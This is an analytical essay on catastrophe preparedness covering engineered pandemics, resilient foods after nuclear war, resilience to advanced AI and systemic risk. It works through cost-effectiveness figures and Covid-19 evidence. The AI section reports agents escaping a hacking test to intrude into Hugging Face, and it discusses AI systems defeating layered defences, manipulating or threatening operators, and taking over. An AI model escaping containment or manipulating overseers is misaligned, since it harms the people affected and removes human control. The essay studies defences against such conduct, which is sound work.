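Prevention mainly means keeping dangerous materials and knowledge from people who would misuse them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists both measures as defenses against biological attacks that use AI. For response and resilience, it lists early detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine, and stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical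 equipment.

A vaccine stockpile helps only if someone has guessed the right pathogen. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, because AI could help people create many different pathogens. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and runs a grant programme at its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation.

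Such defences can be far more effective together than separately. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks halve transmission, each case leads to 1.5 more, and the outbreak keeps growing. If clean air cuts transmission by 40 per cent, each case leads to 1.8 more, and it still grows. If people use both, and the effects multiply, each case leads to:

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new cases

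The outbreak then shrinks. A funder who tested each measure alone might wrongly conclude that neither could stop the disease. Good masks can also improve resilience by letting power and water workers keep working when the disease is everywhere.

If response fails, survival depends on people the pathogen does not reach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Karim Jebari's proposal for self-sufficient, continuously occupied underground refuges. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and people in existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. To add much, refuges would have to protect people in situations where those groups would die or could not rebuild.

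The advice to fund all three layers fits engineered pandemics better than asteroids, because people can do something useful at every stage of a pandemic. The case for response is particularly strong because detection, masks and clean air would also help against natural outbreaks, which are much more common.

### Nuclear winter and resilient foods

Once a nuclear war has begun, people have few chances to respond. Preventing the war would be best, but if that fails, most deaths might come from hunger. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, write that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block sunlight for five to ten years, while the world stores about half a year's food. They cite an estimate that five years of darkness would kill about 90 per cent of those who survived the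 war itself, if trade continued but nobody sent aid or migrated.

Storing several years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave more people hungry now. Denkenberger and colleagues propose preparing to make "resilient foods", which depend less on sunlight than ordinary crops. These include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Simple greenhouses in the tropics might also work. Much of the world's industry would survive outside the target areas, so factories could make some of these foods if people already knew how.

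The study compares research and planning for such foods with work on AI safety. Denkenberger used a survey to help choose the inputs for one version of the model, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The main average inputs for a full-scale nuclear war were as follows.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
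| Time for which the work stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Chance of war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the work would avert | 30% | 20% |

Multiplying the survey version's averages shows how the argument works:

0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30% ≈ 1.5%

Spending $80 million would therefore protect about 1.5 per cent of humanity's long-term potential. This is roughly $0.5 million per basis point, far below Sempere's ambitious threshold of $4.2 million. The model also includes smaller food shocks, which would strengthen the case for spending the money.

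Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the AI safety field would have about 500 researchers when dangerous systems arrived, at a cost of $6 million per career, or $3 billion in total. They also assumed that doubling this work would avert another 3 per cent of bad outcomes. The model then drew thousands of random values from each input's range. The table compares resilient foods with AI safety at the $3 billion level.

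| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times as cost-effective | 100 times |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times | 10 times |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 3 times |

The two versions gave 98 and 99 per cent confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on foods than on AI safety. For the 100 millionth dollar, the figures were 84 and 93 per cent. These percentages describe uncertainty within the model, and Denkenberger and colleagues say that doubts about the model itself significantly reduce their confidence.

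Much of the result depends on very few people's opinions. The survey went to 32 researchers, and a quarter replied, including two of the study's authors. The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, commissioned three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. One reviewer remarked that the other version, which used Sandberg's inputs, was in effect a survey of one person, who was also an author. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs when he chose his own.

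The same reviewer found it absurd that about $86 million could offset some 40 per cent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, noting that someone would also have to spread the knowledge, supply the raw materials and keep distribution working after the war. The authors answered that their figure covered only preparation before a disaster, but agreed it was probably too low and said they had since raised it. The reviewer also criticised the study for not discounting future costs and benefits and for never comparing resilient foods with doing nothing. Without that comparison, a poor project could look good merely because AI safety looked worse.

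Another doubt is how much people would adapt without any preparation. *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, a cost-effectiveness analysis on the EA Forum, points out that food scarcity would force some adaptation anyway, such as farmers changing crops and people no longer feeding grain to animals. Preparation should get credit only for what it adds to this adaptation.

The estimates of risk matter even more than the cost. The superforecasters' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 equals about 0.05 per cent a year, a twelfth of the survey version's figure for war. Their forecasts also imply that such a catastrophe would have only about a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction. The next table keeps the survey version's assumptions about cost and effectiveness but changes the sizes of the two risks.

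| Source of the risk estimates | Resilient foods, cost per basis point | AI safety, cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Survey version of the model | $0.5 million | $57 million |
| Superforecasters (2022) | $140 million | $820 million |
| Ord (2020) | $130 million | $31 million |

These figures are rough. They multiply averages, whereas the full model samples from ranges and gives resilient foods a smaller lead. They also count only the benefits in a nuclear war, and the superforecasters' row omits any permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Even so, they show that the ranking depends on whose forecasts a funder accepts. Resilient foods rank ahead with the superforecasters' figures but behind with Ord's. If the programme cost ten times as much as assumed, resilient foods would rank behind with the superforecasters' figures too.

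Grilo's own estimate is lower than any of these. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, he puts the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, more than a million times below the superforecasters' figure. He advises donors concerned with extinction to focus on AI. Anyone who accepts his estimate would have to justify resilient foods by the lives they could save in a war that humanity survived. That is still a good reason, since billions of people might otherwise starve.

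Preparing for a war might also make one more likely. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal, so an assurance that everyone could still eat after a war might weaken the motive to disarm. Denkenberger and colleagues reduced the benefit of resilient foods by 4 per cent in one version and 0.4 per cent in the other to allow for this. Both numbers are close to guesses, but the effect would have to be many times larger to change the result.

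The comparison is also about where the next hundred million dollars should go, not which field should be larger. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues modeled disasters that shut down factories and power grids in a similar way. They concluded that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total, but that some money should go now to the neglected problem of preparing for these disasters.

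### Resilience to advanced AI

Most work on AI risk tries to prevent developers from building or releasing a dangerous system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience a necessary part of managing AI risk, particularly where prevention is difficult. But it adds that preparing for unknown incidents is hard.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "resilience" more broadly than the three-layer model does. It groups measures by four functions, and the first includes a good deal of prevention.

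| Function | Example for cyberattacks | Example for many AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: make a shock less likely or less severe | Extra checks when people log in | Independent audits before release |
| Absorb: keep vital services running | Isolating infected systems while backups take over | People who can take over when an AI system fails |
| Recover: restore normal service | Rebuilding from copies kept offline | Agreed procedures for incidents |
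| Adapt: become less vulnerable to the next shock | Reporting incidents to a qualified body | Insurance that rewards safety |

Most of these ideas come from experience with other kinds of disaster. The report finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI risks, and that many are at an early stage or have had no systematic evaluation. It also warns that one weak point can undo good preparation elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work.

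Some defensive tools could also help attackers. Software that finds security flaws helps companies repair them and criminals exploit them, so who benefits may depend on who gets the software first and how quickly companies fix the flaws.

In *Building global resilience to AI risks*, Founders Pledge argues that donors should spend more on preparing for what happens after someone deploys a dangerous system. It wants to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. Its suggestions include better ways to shut systems down, training officials to resist blackmail and manipulation, and keeping advanced AI away from nuclear weapons. It also granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats.

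Founders Pledge gives four reasons to fund resilience: it is a backup if prevention fails, it helps against several threats at once, few philanthropists fund it, and it is probably more tractable than prevention. The organization considers it more tractable because competition between companies and between states makes it increasingly hard to stop the release of dangerous systems, while work on resilience can build on existing methods of crisis management.

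The first two reasons are sound, and the third was probably true when Founders Pledge gave it. The claim about tractability is weaker. Emergency planners may find it easy to start work on AI, but that doesn't show how much their plans would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. Founders Pledge offers no estimate of this, and the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is too limited to support one.

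Even so, an incident in July 2026 shows why some capacity for response is necessary. Agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The barriers meant to confine the agents to the test had failed, so people had to discover, trace and contain the intrusion. The damage was far from catastrophic, and the incident is weak evidence about whether the same methods would work against a far more capable system.

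### Could a capable adversary defeat every layer?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an adversary trying to leave no survivors can anticipate how people intend to survive and act against those plans. An AI system might do this, whereas an asteroid cannot change course to avoid a deflection mission.

The danger is that the same ability could defeat several layers at once. Suppose four out of five dangerous AI systems are fairly weak, so that response and resilience each fail against them 10 per cent of the time. The fifth is so capable that each layer fails 90 per cent of the time. Either layer then fails 26 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying 26 per cent by itself suggests that a dangerous system has about a 7 per cent chance of getting through both. The correct answer is:

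(80% × 10% × 10%) + (20% × 90% × 90%) = 17%

The formula c × g × e still holds if e is the chance of failure against systems that have already defeated response. Most of those are the capable ones, so e is about 65 per cent rather than 26. Work that helps only against weak systems would achieve little here, since halving both failure rates against them would lower the total from 17 per cent to 16.4.

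*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same question about technical methods for making AI safe. Using several methods is better than relying on one, because no known method is safe enough alone. But the benefit is much smaller if the methods tend to fail in the same circumstances.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Response can help only in the first kind, so he wants to use resilience to turn impossible cases into costly ones. The defences should rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could require cryptographic permission from a person before acting, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that only people can operate.

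A clever system might still persuade or threaten the person at the controls. Gruetzemacher builds on research that allows for this and aims to force an attacker to use methods, such as persuasion, that carry a real chance of failure or detection. That would make a takeover less certain to succeed and might deter a system that would attempt one only if success were likely.

Resilience could also make response more credible. Containing an AI system that had spread widely might require governments to shut down computer networks or electricity supplies, which would do enormous harm to the public. Leaders will be more willing to do this if they know that people will still have food and medicine, so Gruetzemacher gives priority to food supplies, drug supply chains and backup power. Many of the foods proposed for nuclear winter would be made in factories that need electricity, so methods for growing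 and distributing food without industry would be more useful.

These measures remain untested, and Gruetzemacher's claim that they are politically easy is doubtful for those that require new equipment in every power station. Resilience seems most valuable against accidents, human misuse and moderately capable systems. Prevention remains much more important for the most capable systems, because response and resilience may fail together.

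### New money for resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that known funding for resilience to AI was small. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, had awarded up to £4 million in seed grants, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The report links this gap to AI developers bearing only part of the cost of the risks they create.

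Larger sums have followed. Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants through its AI Resilience programme. The foundation also expects to spend $25 billion in the coming years on this programme and on curing diseases, but has not said how it will divide the money.

The programme covers four areas:

- defences against engineered pandemics
- computer security, especially for important organisations that cannot afford advanced defences
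- the safety of AI models
- the effects of AI on young people

Only part of this work is resilience as the three-layer model defines it. Research on AI model safety is mostly prevention, and research on young people is valuable but has little to do with extinction. The pandemic work includes prevention, detection and protective equipment, and the OpenAI Foundation says it covers both natural outbreaks and those that involve AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Zaremba still worked for OpenAI when the foundation appointed him, so other funders may be better placed to pay for independent checks on the company.

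In July, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for its Emerging Technology and Security Initiative. One of its three aims is to protect power grids, water systems, hospitals and sources of public information against attacks that use AI. The others are to reduce security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and to support rules governing such technologies. The initiative averages $20 million a year across all three aims, while Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone.

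This money weakens the claim that resilience is neglected, at least for computer security and pandemic defences. A donor who relied on Founders Pledge's argument would now need to check what these two foundations plan to fund before making a grant in either area. Neither announcement mentions food supplies, which would matter in a nuclear winter or if a government had to cut the power to contain an AI system.

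## Systemic risk and the case for general preparedness

A government that cut off electricity to contain an AI system would soon face many of the same problems as one whose grid had failed in a storm. In either case, people could go hungry even after a good harvest because food could not reach them. Many researchers who study systemic risk of this kind think society should invest more in general preparedness.

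### How a power failure spreads

Suppose a severe solar storm wrecks the large transformers that supply a region of several million people, and replacements will take weeks to arrive. Other systems might then fail in roughly the following order, though the timing would depend on how well the region had prepared.

| Time | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Trains, traffic lights and card payments | They need mains power, and few have long-lasting batteries |
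| First day or two | Tap water and sewage treatment | Pumps stop and water towers drain |
| First few days | Fuel | Filling stations cannot pump it, while hospitals and phone networks burn diesel in their generators |
| First week | Food and medicine | Chilled stock spoils, and lorries have no fuel to bring more |
| Later | Public order | Police officers stay at home to look after their families, and people take what they cannot buy |

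Repair crews need diesel, working phones and safe roads to restore power, so fuel shortages and looting prolong a blackout, and the longer blackout worsens the shortages. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) warn that the knock-on effects of a long disruption to water or electricity, such as social unrest, could do more harm than the disruption itself.

A simple model shows how much the links between systems matter. If each failure causes k further failures on average, and k is below 1, the expected total (counting the first) is:

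1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The expected number of failures is 2 when k is 0.5, 5 when k is 0.8, and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the spread has no limit in the model. If generators at water pumping stations lowered k from 0.9 to 0.8, they would halve the expected number of failures, whatever had caused the first one. Real networks are much less regular, but the model shows why specialists in systemic risk pay so much attention to connections.

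### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk factors

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, use a formula from disaster research:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In the example above:

- The hazard is the solar storm, the source of the harm.
- Exposure is the contact between the hazard and society, such as long power lines in which the storm induces electric currents.
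- Vulnerability is the weakness that turns this contact into a disaster, such as a lack of spare transformers or of generators for the pumps.

A risk factor is a condition that weakens defences against many risks without itself threatening extinction. A war between great powers, for example, could leave a country without repair crews, spare parts or help from its neighbours. It would also weaken defences against a pandemic or a failed harvest.

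These distinctions become less clear for global disasters. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) points out that air travel can turn a local outbreak into a worldwide one, so the same network affects both exposure and vulnerability. The paper treats exposure as part of vulnerability and adds two terms, amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process that makes a catastrophe much larger than the direct damage from the hazard, as in the power failure. Latent risk becomes active only if the world changes in a particular way. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would create a latent risk, because temperatures would rise quickly if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying.

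### How researchers explain systemic catastrophes

Early research on global catastrophe mostly assessed large hazards one at a time, as Ord did in *The Precipice*. According to Jehn and colleagues, critics found this too simple and began to borrow ideas from disaster research and the study of complex systems.

Avin and colleagues divide a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system fails, some mechanism spreads the failure around the world, and people fail to prevent or limit the damage. After a large asteroid impact, for instance, the critical system is food production and the mechanism is dust in the atmosphere. Other mechanisms include ocean currents, transport networks, and things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. Without a mechanism to spread it, a regional crop failure remains far smaller than a global catastrophe. This classification helps funders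 because one safeguard may block a mechanism that several threats share.

Liu and colleagues think researchers have paid too much attention to sudden, spectacular events. They use the term "boring apocalypse" for a modern equivalent of the way historical civilisations often declined, slowly and through many interacting causes. They also classify vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of an asteroid defence programme, or from negligence, such as growing the same few staple crops everywhere. States also create some on purpose. A nuclear force that can launch as soon as its sensors report an attack is a stronger deterrent but more likely to start a war by accident. General preparedness cannot remove that vulnerability, because the government wants to keep it for deterrence.

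Past collapses are a limited guide to a global one because they were regional and people survived them, often with help or trade from elsewhere. A slow global collapse might be much harder to recover from, but history does not show that it would lead to extinction.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the world has become more vulnerable to very large disruptions because its parts are more connected, it is less diverse, and it relies more on technology that no single person fully understands. In March 2021, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and caused billions of dollars in lost trade income. Human responses can also amplify a shock. When food prices jump, some countries restrict exports, which usually drives prices even higher.

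Some researchers use the word "polycrisis" for several global crises that make one another worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues adopt Lawrence and colleagues' version of the idea, which separates stresses, triggers and crises. For example, heavy dependence on imported grain is a stress, a drought in an exporting country is a trigger, and the resulting hunger and unrest are crises. Relieving the stress could prevent several crises, while dealing with one drought might only postpone them until the next.

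Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the conventional view, an AI catastrophe would be decisive: a superintelligent system would cause it in one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh argues that the risk could also be accumulative, with smaller harms that researchers usually treat as ethical or social problems building up until society passes a critical threshold. Liu and colleagues describe how this might begin. Job losses, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could damage trust so badly that countries stopped cooperating against other dangers, such as engineered pathogens.

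Whether such harms accumulate depends on how quickly society repairs them. If AI reduced public trust by 3 per cent a year and reforms restored 4 per cent, trust would never fall to the threshold. Nobody has measured either rate or shown where the threshold lies, so accumulative risk is plausible but its probability is unknown. Much of the systemic-risk literature is likewise better at explaining how a catastrophe might unfold than at estimating how likely one is.

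### The argument for general preparedness

The argument that many of these researchers make, or come close to making, has four premises:

1. Many different catastrophes would do their damage through the same systems, such as food, power and government.
2. Some catastrophes cannot be foreseen.
3. Certain capacities protect those systems against both foreseen and unforeseen threats.
4. Society spends too little on these capacities.

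If all four are true, society should spend more on general preparedness than it does now. To show that the next dollar would achieve more there than in work on a particular risk, we would still need to compare the marginal value of each.

### Do catastrophes damage the same systems?

The best support for this premise comes from food supply. Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios and found that an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could each block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A funder who studied each hazard separately might never give much to alternative foods, because each hazard alone may seem too unlikely. If the three had a combined probability of 1 per cent, a food programme would deserve as much attention as it would for a single hazard with that probability.

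Arnscheidt and colleagues go further and say that the connected systems people rely on affect almost every global catastrophic risk, except exotic ones such as a change in the physical state of empty space. This is probably correct but too broad to guide a funder, because disasters that damage the same system can require different remedies. Food made in factories would help in a nuclear winter but not in a long power failure. Avin and colleagues accept that relevance to several risks is only a reason to examine a measure more closely. Its priority also depends on how likely the risks are, how well the measure works and what it costs.

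The literature on systemic risk also contains a good argument for targeted work. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, that nine states have nuclear weapons, and that a handful of companies lead AI development. If so few organisations create the hazards, rules aimed at them could be more effective than preparing billions of people for the consequences. But these organisations often profit from creating the hazards, and governments have not removed the incentives.

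### Threats that nobody has foreseen

Someone who listed the threats to humanity in 1930 would have had little reason to include nuclear weapons, because physicists had not yet discovered fission. We have no reason to think today's lists are complete. But a funder cannot infer from this how much of the risk is unforeseen, and any estimate would be close to a guess.

General capacities would not necessarily help either. Large grain reserves built in 1930 would have helped in a nuclear winter 30 years later, but not against a hazard that killed people directly. General preparedness is most promising against unexpected combinations of familiar failures. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention a shortage of new cars in the United States that followed a shortage of computer chips on the other side of the world. Few people foresaw this, but any manufacturer with spare stock or a second supplier was better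 able to cope.

### What benefit-cost studies can show

The evidence that preparation works comes mainly from ordinary disasters. A benefit-cost study of flood defences, for example, estimates how often floods will happen and how much damage the defences would prevent. It then divides the expected savings over the life of the project by the cost. A ratio above 1 means that the expected savings exceed the cost.

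An invented example shows why a good benefit-cost ratio is weak evidence that an investment will help in an extreme disaster. A city can buy generators for its water pumps for $10 million that will last 30 years. Over that time, it expects six ordinary blackouts, and the generators would save $5 million in each. There is also a 3 per cent chance of a month-long blackout, in which the generators would save $200 million if the city can keep them fuelled, but almost nothing if the fuel runs out.

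| | Expected savings | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Generators fail in the long blackout | $30 million | 3.0 |
| Generators work in the long blackout | $36 million | 3.6 |

The city should buy the generators either way. But a high ratio based on ordinary blackouts doesn't show whether the generators would work in the long one. A funder who cares mainly about the long blackout would do better to test the fuel supply or pay for a larger tank.

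### Did preparation reduce deaths from Covid-19?

Covid-19 provided a larger test. In October 2019, shortly before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Most of the index concerns disease, but one of its six categories, "risk environment", covers general conditions such as effective government and sound infrastructure.

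The first results were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a 2020 analysis, found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The relationship was weak, and countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths rather than fewer. The World Health Organization's own preparedness assessments did no better, with a correlation of 0.37.

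Timing is part of the explanation, because the virus reached some well-connected, well-prepared countries early, and the first death rates partly reflected where it had arrived. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) tracked the larger EU countries and the UK. The correlation between preparedness scores and deaths per person was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

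Better-prepared countries also recorded a larger share of their deaths. In countries with weak surveillance, the true toll was commonly 50 to 100 times the reported one. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared death rates 300 days after each country's first case, adjusting for income. A 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. Correcting for incomplete data changed this to 7 per cent fewer deaths, and also correcting for age changed it to about 10 per cent fewer. Even the last figure was only borderline statistically significant.

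Age matters because Covid-19 mainly killed older people, and richer countries tend to have older populations. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) likewise attributes the early results largely to age, misclassified deaths, earlier outbreaks and oversimplified analysis.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), the largest re-analysis, covered 183 countries. It used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic) in 2020 and 2021. For each country, the researchers calculated how many people would have died if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the same rate as in the United States, then divided the excess deaths by that number. A ratio of 2 would mean that a country had done twice as badly as the United States, given the ages of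 its people.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. When the researchers also adjusted for income per person, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.35), which is about 12 per cent of the population-weighted average of 1.79.

This result should be treated with caution. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They argue that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which may be a fair point, but the conclusion still depends on which model of unrecorded deaths is right. According to the GHS Index website, the researchers came from Brown University, the Gates Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

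The individual scores suggest which kinds of preparation mattered. These correlations with the age-adjusted death ratio do not allow for income.

| What the index scored | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

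The most general capacities had the strongest relationship with survival, while emergency drills had almost none. This gives only limited support to general preparedness, because effective government and good infrastructure are also features of rich countries, and few donors can buy either.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of wealth in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the study analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was statistically insignificant in most years. It concludes that the index may measure a country's general strength better than it measures what preparation adds.

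Their result does not prove that preparation adds nothing, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, and their sample contained few poor countries. Early detection was also associated with lower mortality in 2021 in a model that adjusted for level of development. Together, the studies make it unlikely that preparedness was useless or harmful, as the first results had suggested. They provide moderate evidence that it saved lives, though nobody can say with confidence how many.

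### Do these results carry over to extreme disasters?

Covid-19 killed far less than a tenth of humanity, and in most places the power stayed on and enough people kept working. In a much deadlier pandemic, nurses and grid operators might stay at home, and the hospital capacity that saved lives in 2020 might then be useless. Avin and colleagues consider conventional disaster responses, such as recovery and compensation, inadequate for threats that leave little time to react and no second chance.

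Some measures that work well in ordinary disasters could make extreme ones worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, independently of the others. On average, one falls each year, and the chance that all of them fall together is negligible. Suppose that tying them together cuts the chance of any ladder falling to 0.1 per cent a year, but any fall brings down all 100. The average loss drops from one ladder a year to a tenth of a ladder, and decades may pass without an accident. But the chance of losing every ladder rises from almost nothing to 0.1 per cent a year.

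International trade and mutual aid can work in the same way. They protect a country well when it has a bad harvest, because others can send food, but they help much less when every country has one at once. Someone who studied only ordinary disasters would underrate local food stores, varied crops and power stations that staff can run by hand. These measures seem wasteful in most years, but they still work when no outside help is coming.

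Computer models are one way to study disasters that have never happened. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years. In most of them, civilisation steadily uses up a stock of resources. If the stock runs out or a random hazard strikes, civilisation collapses, lies dormant for up to about a century, and then restarts with part of the original stock. The results depended most on how fast civilisation used resources and how much of the stock it recovered after a collapse. Blanco and colleagues suggest that reducing consumption may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards.

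That conclusion depends heavily on how Blanco and colleagues built the model. In one scenario, civilisation starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so it must collapse within about 333 years even if no hazard strikes. They also chose most of the values to fit their scenarios rather than basing them on observations. Most importantly, civilisation in the model always restarts after a collapse, so the model cannot show whether resilience is worth more than preventing extinction.

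### How much is breadth worth?

Critics can argue that broad measures are too weak in the worst cases. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards are so extreme that reducing vulnerability and exposure hardly helps, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. A sufficiently capable AI system might be another such hazard.

Suppose, for example, that a broad measure removes 1 per cent of the risk from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. For the same price, a funder could buy masks that remove 3 per cent of the pathogen risk, or pay for an AI safety project that removes 2 per cent of the AI risk. These effects are invented, but the sizes of the risks come from estimates by Ord and the superforecasters.

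| Percentage points of risk removed | Ord | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Broad measure | 0.131 | 0.0046 |
| Broad measure, if it does nothing about AI | 0.031 | 0.0008 |
| Masks | 0.090 | 0.0003 |
| AI safety project | 0.200 | 0.0076 |

The AI project ranks first on both sets of estimates. AI makes up most of the total risk in each, so if a measure already works against AI, making it work against the other two risks as well adds only 31 per cent to its value on Ord's figures and 22 per cent on the superforecasters'. If the broad measure does nothing about AI, it is worth less than the masks on Ord's figures but more on the superforecasters', where nuclear war is the larger of the other two risks.

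This is a serious objection for a funder who cares only about extinction and thinks AI is by far the largest threat. It is weaker for a funder who also cares about recoverable disasters, because nuclear war and pandemics then make up more of the total risk. The table also leaves out unforeseen risks. If these added 3 percentage points to Ord's total and the broad measure removed 1 per cent of them, the measure's value would rise from 0.131 to 0.161 points, which is still less than the AI project's.

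### Is general preparedness underfunded?

There is good theoretical reason to expect individual organisations to underinvest in resilience, because its benefits spread across society. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

But governments exist partly to solve such problems, and they already spend heavily on hospitals and emergency services. Arnscheidt and colleagues reply that public institutions have little incentive to prepare for large events without precedent. Both points are probably right, but they apply to different capacities. Voters notice a late ambulance, but not the lack of a national plan to distribute food during a month without electricity.

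A funder can therefore ask who would pay for a particular capacity if she did not. This will often lead her to measures that are useful only in extreme disasters, since governments have a reason to pay for those that also help in ordinary ones. But measures useful only in extreme disasters also have the least evidence behind them.

### Can anyone tell whether it works?

If a country prepares for a catastrophe that never comes, nobody can observe how many lives the preparation would have saved. Work on a particular risk has the same problem, since a century without an engineered pandemic would not prove that DNA screening had prevented one. But a targeted project usually has a clearer intermediate goal. A funder can check whether a screening system catches dangerous orders, while "a more resilient society" is too vague to check without first defining it.

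Simons and colleagues adapted a set of indicators, first used to assess Australia, to judge how a company that deploys AI agents affects society's resilience. The indicators cover how far the company's products make society more vulnerable, how well they help people cope with a failure, and how they help people adapt over time. As a trial, the researchers applied the indicators to Microsoft's public documents. Such documents show what a company says it does, which may differ from how its safeguards perform in an emergency.

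Simons and colleagues also acknowledge that resilience is always resilience to something, which counts against any measure that is supposed to protect against everything. The better proposals specify a capacity and the conditions under which it should work, such as delivering drinking water to a city for 30 days without mains power. A city can test that in an exercise without deciding whether a solar storm, a cyberattack or a war will cause the outage.

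### Collective intelligence as a shared capacity

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) propose strengthening collective intelligence, which could answer several of these objections. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve many kinds of problem by combining information that its members hold separately. Yang and Sandberg compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps the walker recover from a gust of wind or a shake of the body. Almost every response to a catastrophe depends on groups such as cabinets, laboratories and international bodies, so better group decisions could improve those responses.

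Yang and Sandberg review experiments in which small groups brainstormed, negotiated and solved mathematical and moral problems. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than their individual skill. Groups did better when members spoke for roughly equal amounts of time and were good at reading social cues. Varied knowledge also helped, but discussion could make results worse if members copied one another.

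Unlike food stores, better group judgement can help prevent a catastrophe as well as limit the damage. Yang and Sandberg give the example of the small network of scientists who discovered and documented damage to the ozone layer, and whose work led international organisations to act. Group judgement is also easier to evaluate than most forms of preparedness, because a funder can score forecasts as events unfold. In one experiment, a prediction market, where people bet on future events, forecast disease rates more accurately than a projection of past trends.

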